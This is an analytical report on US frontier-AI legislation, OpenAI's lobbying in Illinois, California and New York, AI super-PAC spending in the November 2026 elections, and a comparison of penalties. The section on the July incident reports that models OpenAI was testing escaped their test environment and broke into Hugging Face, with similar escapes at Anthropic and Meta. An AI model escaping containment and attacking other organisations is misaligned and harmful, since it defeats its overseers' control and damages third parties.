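In Illinois, OpenAI first favored a very different bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February. It would have protected developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even when a model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, according to Fortune (2026). To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

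The table compares the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) with the act that Pritzker signed.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | A condition of protection from liability | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Independent audits | None in the synopsis | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability for disasters | Removed, unless the developer was reckless or acted on purpose | Existing law unchanged |
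| What a developer may do instead | Accept the EU's safety requirements, or sign an agreement with a federal agency | Follow a federal rule that is about as strict and also requires audits |
| Outcome | Died in committee | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

The alternatives in SB 3444 closely resemble those OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to accept in August 2025, but in Illinois a developer that used them would also have gained protection from lawsuits.

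OpenAI testified for the bill in April. Anthropic opposed it, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Wisor told WIRED that the bill had little chance, and that 90 percent of the people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as he described it, seems leading, but a result that lopsided would still worry legislators.

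In the week SB 315 got its new text, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability protection in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed that bill as a step towards coordinated safety rules, had been "silent" on the liability clause, and had been misunderstood, according to Miller (2026), who quoted Transformer's report in *It's just a bill*.

Her explanation is hard to accept. The official synopsis presents protection from liability as the bill's main effect and publishing a safety policy as a condition for getting it. A company could hardly support the safety rules without noticing that protection. But OpenAI did give up the protection, and on 13 May it endorsed SB 315 instead. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May and sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee the next day. Cunningham became a sponsor of SB 315.

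### "Reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism". Since Congress hasn't set a national standard, the company encourages large states to pass closely matching laws. He told Politico in May that he wanted a few big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). Illinois legislators estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, with only about a fifth of the population.

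Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology companies persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates thought those laws favoured the industry, mainly because people could not sue over violations. SB 315 doesn't let people sue over violations either, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws. SB 3444 would have cut back those rights for the worst disasters.

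OpenAI started supporting SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and then backed the laws in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, the company published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. After Pritzker signed the bill, OpenAI praised the act's audits in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper.

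New York is the less convincing example of the company's support. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the RAISE Act before endorsing it, by pressing Governor Hochul to align it with California's law. Calvin has his own quarrel with OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

Lehane's comments partly support him. He told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, whom he called "incredibly important". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions and called the suggestion "a slap in the face" to the people who had worked on the laws. Lehane had reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, just as Newsom's office had reason to deny it. The California record is closer to the spokesperson's version, because the exemption OpenAI requested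 in its letter barely made it into SB 53. In New York, Hochul's redline fits Lehane's account much better.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) set out the core elements he wanted every state to share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements. Only Illinois requires the audits, so he was in effect asking California and New York to require them too.

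In the same article he warned states against "policy creep". He described other provisions as things legislators add to win votes, and wanted states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to the federal government. Wisor's next goal, an outside judgement of whether a model is safe to release, would be such a review. Lehane's plan therefore accepted a stronger law than California's but would make it hard for any state to go much further than Illinois.

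He also called the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward", though it still included the three-year freeze on state rules. He didn't explicitly endorse the freeze, but OpenAI evidently saw the state laws as a route to a federal law and was open to one that would replace them.

### The July incident and the request to California

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

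Politico found that none of this triggered SB 53's reporting duty. The law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. Its one exception is for models that deceive their own developers, and a break-in at another company that injures nobody doesn't clearly fit it. Illinois copied these definitions, so the act Pritzker signed that month has the same gap.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger security rules throughout a model's development. According to The Next Web, it was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

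SB 53 already dealt with the risks of models used inside a company, but it did not specifically require developers to monitor a model during training and stop it from attacking outsiders.

The definition is narrow and closely fits what had happened at OpenAI. A model that damaged another company's systems without exposing data might fall outside it. As reported, the request dealt more with monitoring and security than with disclosure. On 3 August, eighteen days before OpenAI made its proposal, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks.

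OpenAI asked very late in the legislative session. California's legislature finishes at the end of August, and a bill must be public for 72 hours before its final vote, so a sponsor would have had about a week to find a suitable bill and write the amendment. Neither Newsom's office nor Senator Wiener's responded when Politico asked about the idea.

The request does not appear to have succeeded in 2026. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's signature, and none of them, as Forkast describes them, extends SB 53 to models in training. OpenAI would surely have included its own proposal if the legislature had just passed it. By late August the company hadn't said whether it would monitor its models in this way without a law.

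### SB 813, AB 1405 and the call for a federal law

Of the four bills, SB 813 would require independent assessments of AI risks and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast. The other two deal with children's safety and biological threats.

AB 1405 would help with the problem TechNet raised in Illinois, because an audit is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. SB 813 could be more important if its assessors judge how dangerous a model is, since Illinois's auditors check only whether a developer has followed the rules and its own framework. California's legislature returned to outside scrutiny a year after removing it from SB 53, though through separate bills.

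In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory federal rules. Lehane had told the Guardian in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected the law early in 2027, when the new Congress arrives. His July article had proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced models and that developers meet requirements on audits, incident reports, security and whistleblowers.

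A pause mechanism goes beyond anything in the state laws and is much closer to the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act than to the voluntary cooperation that OpenAI offered Washington in March 2025. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute that promotes outside verification of AI, noted in the Guardian that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. He wrote that they can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

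### Why OpenAI changed its position

The July incident came too late to explain most of the change, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits two months earlier, in May. It does explain the August request, whose wording follows the incident closely, and it probably made the September endorsements easier. It also left the company with damage to repair. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a cynical reading, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

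The effect of pressure from employees is harder to trace. In July, 1,134 people working in AI asked Washington for a way to slow the AI race, according to The Next Web. Some OpenAI staff had also given money to Bores while the company's president, Greg Brockman, funded the super PAC attacking him. These actions show dissent, but nothing on record connects it to a particular decision about a state law.

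OpenAI's wish for a single standard explains more of its turn. The company had asked for uniform rules in its 2025 letter to Newsom, and still wanted them in 2026, after a law overriding the states had failed twice in Congress. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. Gizmodo was more critical, describing AI companies as doing all they could to "work the refs". Lehane also argued that government rules would give the public more confidence in AI, which an unpopular industry needs.

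OpenAI accepted audits that the other two state laws don't require, so a wish for uniformity doesn't explain its decision. Calvin told Politico he would have expected the company to push for an Illinois law that matched the other two, and was pleasantly surprised when it didn't. He called its earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and Illinois a "deliberate reset". The timing fits his account. OpenAI had just been criticised for backing the liability bill, and Anthropic was supporting SB 315, so opposing the audits would have made OpenAI look worse than its closest rival. The audits also cost a company of its size very little.

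Calvin remained sceptical. In August he called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", and said reverse federalism "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". But he welcomed the company's admission that a model can be dangerous before its release, because legislators still found the idea novel.

Others saw an attempt to keep competitors out. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI, said that monitoring during development would need staff, technology and internal policies. Younger companies could less easily afford these, he said, which could give established developers a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had made the same point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage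 teams often cannot". Kimura also thought the protections might be needed anyway.

Kimura's argument repeats the regulatory capture objection, and the $500 million revenue threshold is the main reason to doubt it. A startup below that figure doesn't need an auditor or a safety framework in any of the three states. His warning depends on the new duties eventually reaching more companies. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect the number of models above 10^26 operations to grow from a handful today to more than 200 by 2030, but the main duties would still apply only to developers with revenue above the threshold.

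OpenAI had a better reason to worry about developers of its own size. After the incident it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rival that had not taken the same precautions could use the time to catch up. A Google DeepMind employee, one of the 1,134 who had written to Washington, told Dixit that only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A law that imposed the same precautions on every large developer would spare OpenAI that disadvantage. Anthropic had given much the same reason for endorsing SB 53.

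## AI money in the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The two AI funding networks that had fought over Alex Bores both claimed success. Leading the Future, whose main donors are the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

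These are large sums for a single issue, but others in the technology industry spent far more. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Two win rates that don't measure influence

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59 percent. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that count, and wins in both would raise its rate to 90 percent.

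A fund can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In the same election, 169 of the 185 tracked candidates backed by pro-Israel political committees won, a rate of 91 percent, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026). Yet the committees lost the race on which they had reportedly spent the most. They spent nearly $30 million to stop Abdul El-Sayed from winning the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, and he won both the primary and the seat.

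Many of Leading the Future's candidates were favourites too. In the Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, it backed Republicans whom President Trump had endorsed, and Fox News (2026) described two of the three as frontrunners. Spending on primaries was sensible because in a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress. In Illinois, for instance, the fund spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean beat several left-wing Democrats, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Any effect the money had there came in the primary, so Bean's win in November doesn't show whether it made a difference.

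Both networks had spent most of their money long before November. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, according to The Intercept's late-October analysis of their federal filings, as summarised by HR NEWS (2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

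Those sums come to about $59 million, roughly half of the $117 million that the networks' overall totals imply. The larger totals may include spending on state races, ads that name no candidate, and running costs. The figures in the filings are safer for comparing the two sides' effect on Congress.

The national swing to the Democrats also distorts the win rates. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, drawing on reports in WIRED and TechCrunch, noted that most of the fund's candidates in competitive races lost, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, both Republicans for whom it had spent more than $500,000. When the fund entered Flint's primary, Fox News had called his district reliably Republican. The fund may have thought the seat was safe, but it later became competitive.

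Public First's win rate was lower partly because its races were harder. It spent more than a fifth of its money on Bores, who lost. It also spent more than $1.6 million defending Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, against a progressive primary challenger. Foushee won narrowly, so Public First's money is more likely to have made a difference there than Leading the Future's was in most of its safe seats, though the close result doesn't prove it did.

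### Building the Future and Guardrails Alliance

The Leading the Future network spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate, although Trump had won her state by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts this spending at more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks. The two figures may overlap, so their sum could overstate the total.

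Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. HotNews.ro's *Alegeri SUA* reported that her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and demanded a two-year moratorium. Bores had similarly campaigned on the money spent attacking him. The same donors spent money to support Graham, but this still gave Andrews an issue to campaign on.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, launched in June to counter groups like Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million against Flint, about twice what Leading the Future's Republican arm reportedly spent for him. It also spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and both men lost. The swing to the Democrats alone could explain Flint's defeat but not Gomez's, because Democrats were winning everywhere else. Gomez may still have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

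### Meta's money in the states

Meta concentrated on state elections. It gave $20 million to a California super PAC that it launched in August 2025, and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which it announced the next month. Brian Rice, its vice-president of public policy, justified the effort by citing a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025). Meta had registered no position on SB 53, so its super PACs show more clearly how much it cared about state laws.

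Two further committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, supported Republicans and Democrats respectively, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The first targets were Republican candidates in Texas, where Meta was building three data centres, and at least four races for the Illinois legislature. State campaigns are cheap, so $65 million could have a large effect.

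Meta's super PACs then refunded the company $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

In California, Meta's committee spent $2.6 million on five Democrats running for the legislature, three of whom will be new members, according to L.A. Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Most of that money went to Scott Sakakihara, who won a Senate seat and, like Bores, had worked at Palantir. The committee also spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

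Meta and Google were the main funders of a second committee, California Leads, which spent $17 million, mostly on moderate Democrats running against candidates closer to the unions. In one Assembly district in Orange and Los Angeles counties, it was among several groups that together spent $9.2 million attacking the labour leader Ada Briceño or promoting her rival, Mark Pulido. Two local card rooms spent $500,000 to support her. Briceño, who had led Pulido in her own polling, said the money was "absolutely" why he got through the primary. She may well be right, given how much more was spent against her than for her, though losing candidates often make this claim.

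California Leads also backed three Republicans who lost, including a sitting state senator, Tony Strickland. The group says it doesn't promote any particular issue, so its victories can't count as votes against AI regulation. At least nine moderate, business-backed Democrats will enter the 120-member legislature. They couldn't block a bill like SB 53, which passed the Assembly with 18 votes to spare, but they could matter more in committee, where SB 53 lost its audit requirement.

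Chris Larsen, the Anthropic investor who had also pledged money to help Bores, was another large donor to moderate Democrats in California. He was a principal funder of Grow California, which spent $24 million. The division between "pro-AI" and "pro-safety" money is less useful for describing someone like him, because a donor can want both a frontier AI law in New York and business-friendly legislators in Sacramento.

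### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel go to Congress

Public First helped elect two candidates who had worked on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won a swing seat there. He had made his work on AI law central to his campaign, although Governor Polis had signed a weaker replacement for the act in May.

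Legislators weighing Bores's defeat can now also consider two bill authors who won. But Leading the Future didn't run a campaign like the one against Bores in either race, so these wins don't show that an author could survive one. Rutinel also benefited from the national swing, and San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case.

Wiener may have influence on the next federal bill beyond his one vote, because he has already negotiated two frontier bills with the companies. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines and whistleblower protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Independent verification would restore the kind of outside scrutiny he had to give up in SB 53.

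### Candidates who didn't stay bought

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that the fund's donors oppose. He had political reasons to do so, since the sitting Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also resisted federal efforts to override state laws, and a new governor has little interest in giving up power to Washington.

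Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's top beneficiaries, is a less clear case. After his election he called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". His language resembles Public First's, but Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework with guardrails. His statement did not cover how strict the rules should be or whether they should replace state laws, the issues on which the two networks disagree.

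The fund got closer to what it wanted with Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who spoke of preserving "American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation. It spent nearly $600,000 for him. It also backed Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in his June primary. Obernolte already favoured overriding state laws, so the fund was probably rewarding his position rather than changing it, but it still has an ally whose agreement matters in the negotiation.

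Public First's allies have mostly been consistent so far. Foushee promised after the election to demand federal transparency and technical standards for AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican the group supported, had already introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. They were easier to keep as allies because Public First asked them to support popular policies.

### The donors who pulled back

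Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future in September. NDTV Profit linked the decision to "massive pushback" from OpenAI employees after the Bores race.

The cancellation came as OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules. The gift would also have embarrassed the company, because its president would have been paying to defeat politicians who write such rules.

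Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who had opposed the RAISE Act, distanced himself from the fund in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. He also started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats, who were about to win. He had been the fund's only named Democratic donor, so his departure made it harder for the fund to present itself as bipartisan, though it kept supporting candidates from both parties.

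Leading the Future did little in the general election, even though its last filings before the vote showed it still had $34 million. The Intercept concluded that the industry had held back once it saw how the public felt about data centres. Another reason is that the fund preferred safe seats, where most races were over after the primary. Because the fund wasn't short of money, Brockman's decision did more to reduce what it can spend in future than what it spent in 2026.

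Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in addition to the company's gifts to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to HR NEWS. Amodei gave far less than Brockman, but both men helped fund a political fight over rules that would apply to their companies.

### How much voters cared about AI

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* by Nazzaro and Frazin. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56 percent as referring to AI and data centres together. By contrast, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026).

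Results from polls taken between those two, and from one taken after the election, spanned the whole range. The earlier polls include Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), which covered competitive districts; Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026); and a poll for The Argument magazine, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Republican firm Cygnal conducted the post-election poll, which its founder described at an event reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

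| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | January | Ranking of 39 issues | AI came 29th |
| Navigator Research | May | The most important issue for Congress | 1 percent chose AI |
| The Argument | May to June | The voter's two top issues | 6 percent named AI |
| Pew Research Center | Published in October | Is each of 16 issues very important to your vote? | 44 percent said so of AI, which came 11th |
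| NBC News exit poll | November | Were data centres a crucial or major factor? | 56 percent said yes |
| Cygnal | After the election | What drove your vote | 1 percent chose AI |

The wording of the questions explains most of the gap between NBC's 56 percent and Cygnal's 1 percent. Both polls concerned the same election, and opinion can't have shifted that much between them. Voters who rate issues one at a time can rate several as important, and in Pew's poll 84 percent called the economy important. Voters who must pick one issue choose the economy or something similar, and almost none choose AI.

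AI ranked only 29th partly because Blue Rose asked its question six months before the Hugging Face break-in and before most of the fights over data centres. AI had still gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. It also ranked above guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, so 29th place was better than it sounds. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank sympathetic to the industry, dismissed the survey as a messaging document for Democrats. But if Blue Rose had wanted to exaggerate voters' interest in AI, it probably would not have published that ranking.

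Data centres are the most important issue in judging what the exit poll means for frontier AI laws. A data centre can raise electricity bills, use a town's water and make noise whether or not an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon. Voters sided with the opponents of data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. In an August survey reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent of adults opposed data centres in their communities. When respondents gave their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment and only 13 percent mentioned a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

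Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, sees a closer connection. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, she told Holzman that people in her group's research objected most to data centres built specifically for AI. She has a stake in that finding, but the exit polls partly support her. Two thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that these voters tended to oppose a data centre near them.

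It is harder to show that the issue moved votes. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who disliked Trump for other reasons may have turned against data centres because he championed them. Most Republicans also opposed local data centres, according to CBS News, but still voted Republican. A Republican consultant quoted by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* ranked the party's ties to technology companies behind the top factors, which included the Iran war and its effects at home.

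A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters will punish support for a nearby data centre, but that few will notice a vote on incident reports or safety frameworks. The public mood makes it safer to vote for a frontier AI law but creates little demand for one specifically.

### What the new majorities can do

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach a vote, and have the power to summon executives to testify. They can also stop any bill that would override state AI laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are therefore safer from Congress than they were, but no safer from the administration's lawsuits.

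Passing a law is much harder. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

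NDTV Profit pointed out that this favours opponents of regulation, who need to win at only one of these stages. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a law. The group can probably help block a strict federal law, but a deadlock would leave the state laws it objects to in force.

Some AI measures have Republican support. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a Democrat have proposed making developers liable for hacking by AI agents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

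Democrats are also divided over how far AI regulation should go. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, which goes much further than the audits and reports in the FRONTIER Act. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them. If the majority spends its first year on bills that no Republican will support, it will hold hearings but enact no federal law.

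Congress could get around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign, much as Republicans tried to add preemption to the defence bill in 2025. Democrats would now control the drafting but would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

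## The cases compared: what decided how strong a law could be

Between 2024 and 2026, seven attempts to write rules for frontier developers got far enough for someone to accept, rewrite or block them. The table leaves out the federal moratorium, which concerned whether states could write such rules.

| Case | First proposed | Adopted | Developers | Veto player | Outside event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
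| SB 1047, California | Tests before release, a ban on unreasonably risky releases, liability | Nothing | Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta. Lukewarm: Anthropic, after amendments | Governor Newsom | Some Democrats in Congress urged a veto |
| EU code | Safety frameworks, with discrimination among the compulsory risks | Safety frameworks covering four compulsory risks | For: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral. In part: xAI. Against: Meta | The Commission and the member states' AI Board | The Act's duties took effect on a fixed date |
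| SB 53, California | Whistleblower protection and public computing; by July, also frameworks and audits | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | For: Anthropic. Sought an exemption: OpenAI. Silent: Google, Meta, Microsoft | Governor Newsom | The Working Group's report; the moratorium's defeat |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans with outside review; by June 2025, a ban on dangerous releases | SB 53's text, with a 72-hour deadline and a supervising office | For, once rewritten: OpenAI. Silent: Meta | Governor Hochul | SB 53 became law; Trump's executive order |
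| HB 286, Utah | Much like SB 53, plus child protection plans | Nothing | The White House, rather than a developer, led the opposition | The state Senate | The White House's letter |
| SB 315, Illinois | A stricter House bill with child protection duties | Frameworks, 72-hour reports, yearly audits | For: OpenAI, Anthropic | Governor Pritzker | Criticism of OpenAI for backing a liability shield |
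| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Federal rules with a three-year freeze on state rules | Pending in December 2026 | OpenAI welcomed the first draft | The Senate's 60-vote rule, then President Trump | The Hugging Face break-in; Democrats won Congress |

Seven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they aren't independent, because New York copied California and Illinois copied both. It is better to test each explanation against the case it explains worst.

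### Developers' endorsements

These cases are consistent with the idea that a developer's endorsement makes passage possible. SB 53 and SB 315 had endorsements and became law, while SB 1047 had a hesitant letter from Anthropic and did not.

Developer support explains the outcome in New York least well. The legislature passed the strictest version of the RAISE Act almost unanimously in June 2025, without a public endorsement from any major developer. In Illinois, Anthropic supported the stricter House bill, but the sponsor of that bill's Senate version dropped it in favor of SB 315.

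Endorsements may affect what a bill contains more than whether it passes. Yearly audits stayed in the bill only in Illinois, where the developers' support had weakened the trade associations' objections, though that is a single case.

### What leading firms already do

Another explanation is that laws pass when they require what the leading firms already do. SB 53 is the clearest example. Before the bill passed, Transformer observed that it would require a handful of powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already published, though inconsistently. The EU code went further, but most of its large signatories had a safety framework before they signed. SB 1047 would have introduced a release ban and new liability, neither of which any company had volunteered for.

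Illinois fits this account least well. Its House voted 110 to 0 to require yearly outside audits with a published report, though such audits were not general practice among developers. Utah also fits poorly, because HB 286 failed even though it would have required little of large developers that California didn't already require.

Companies' existing practice seems to predict how hard they fight a law, but it's a poor guide to how strong the law can be, partly because companies choose their own practices. A legislature that waits for the industry to adopt a safeguard before requiring it lets the industry decide how strong the law can be.

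### The governor's consent

The veto player account best explains what happened to the strictest provisions. The California and New York legislatures both passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but Newsom vetoed California's and Hochul had New York's removed. No state has created new liability for AI catastrophes, and Newsom's influence on that question began before SB 53 was written. Transformer noted that the report from the Working Group he had convened did not seriously discuss legal liability.

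The account explains the loss of California's audits less well. The sponsors described negotiations with Newsom's administration before the September amendments, but the audits had already been cut in the previous round. His staff may have asked for that cut too, though nothing on record shows it.

Hochul's case also shows that a governor's first offer isn't necessarily her limit, since she improved on hers within ten days.

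Utah fits the pattern worst, because the governor never had to decide. A letter from the White House was enough to stop the bill in the state Senate, though the White House has no formal role in making Utah's laws. In Illinois, there is little sign that Pritzker set the limits. Legislators had settled most of them in talks before the text appeared.

A veto player's power depends on what happens if they refuse. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers faced no state law on catastrophic risk, so he could demand almost anything in exchange for signing the next bill. In Europe, the AI Act was already in force. If the Commission had rejected the code, or every developer had refused to sign it, companies would still have owed the duties in Articles 53 and 55, with less guidance on how to meet them. Refusal was therefore a weak threat, which is a large part of why the EU's rules ended up stricter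 than California's.

SB 53 also changed what a veto would mean in New York. By December 2025 the largest developers would have been under California's rules even if Hochul had vetoed the bill, so she could offer the sponsors those rules with almost no added burden on the industry. For the same reason, the sponsors had little to lose by rejecting a plain copy of SB 53, and they got more by doing so.

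### Campaign money

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to end Alex Bores's career. If this deterred bill sponsors, the effect should have appeared in the legislative sessions that followed.

Illinois again fits the pattern worst. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed her first frontier bill in February 2026, three months after the fund named its target. The fund and Meta's committees spent money on Illinois races, but the Republican leaders of both chambers still signed on to SB 315.

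The test is imperfect because OpenAI supported SB 315 and OpenAI's president was one of the fund's largest donors, so the fund had little reason to threaten the bill's sponsors. The test also leaves out any bills that legislators were too afraid to write, which nobody can count.

Rogelberg looked at 35 elections up to late June 2026 and judged that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their political spending. The strongest evidence that the spending deterred politicians is still the timing of Hochul's redline, which would mean it influenced a governor rather than a bill's sponsor.

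### What consent cost in penalties

If a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue broke its own safety framework once, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* would cap the penalty at $1 million, the limit per violation for a company of any size. The original RAISE Act, which New York's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) reproduces, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's limit for a company this size is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million.

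| Law | Highest penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.01% | About 53 minutes |
| RAISE Act, original | $10 million | 0.1% | About 9 hours |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | About 11 days |

To win Hochul's signature, New York's legislators accepted a cut in the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, which replaces the original text, sets the same amount as California's law.

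The figures are maximum penalties, and a court or the Commission could impose far less. California's cap applies to each violation, so a company that broke several duties could owe several million dollars. The Attorney General would still need to prove 300 violations to match the single European maximum.

As a rough illustration, if a developer expects an even chance of being caught and fined the maximum, breaking the rule is profitable when it earns the company more than half the penalty. That threshold is $500,000 under SB 53, $5 million under the original RAISE Act and $150 million under the EU's rules. For a company that takes in $27 million a day, releasing a new model a week earlier could easily be worth more than the first two amounts.

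By this reckoning, even New York's original penalty was too small to stop a valuable release. The bill was strong because it banned dangerous releases and let the Attorney General seek an injunction, which could have kept a model off the market however much it would have earned. Hochul's rewrite removed both provisions, which weakened the law more than reducing the penalty did. The smaller penalty got more attention, perhaps because it is easier to put in a headline.

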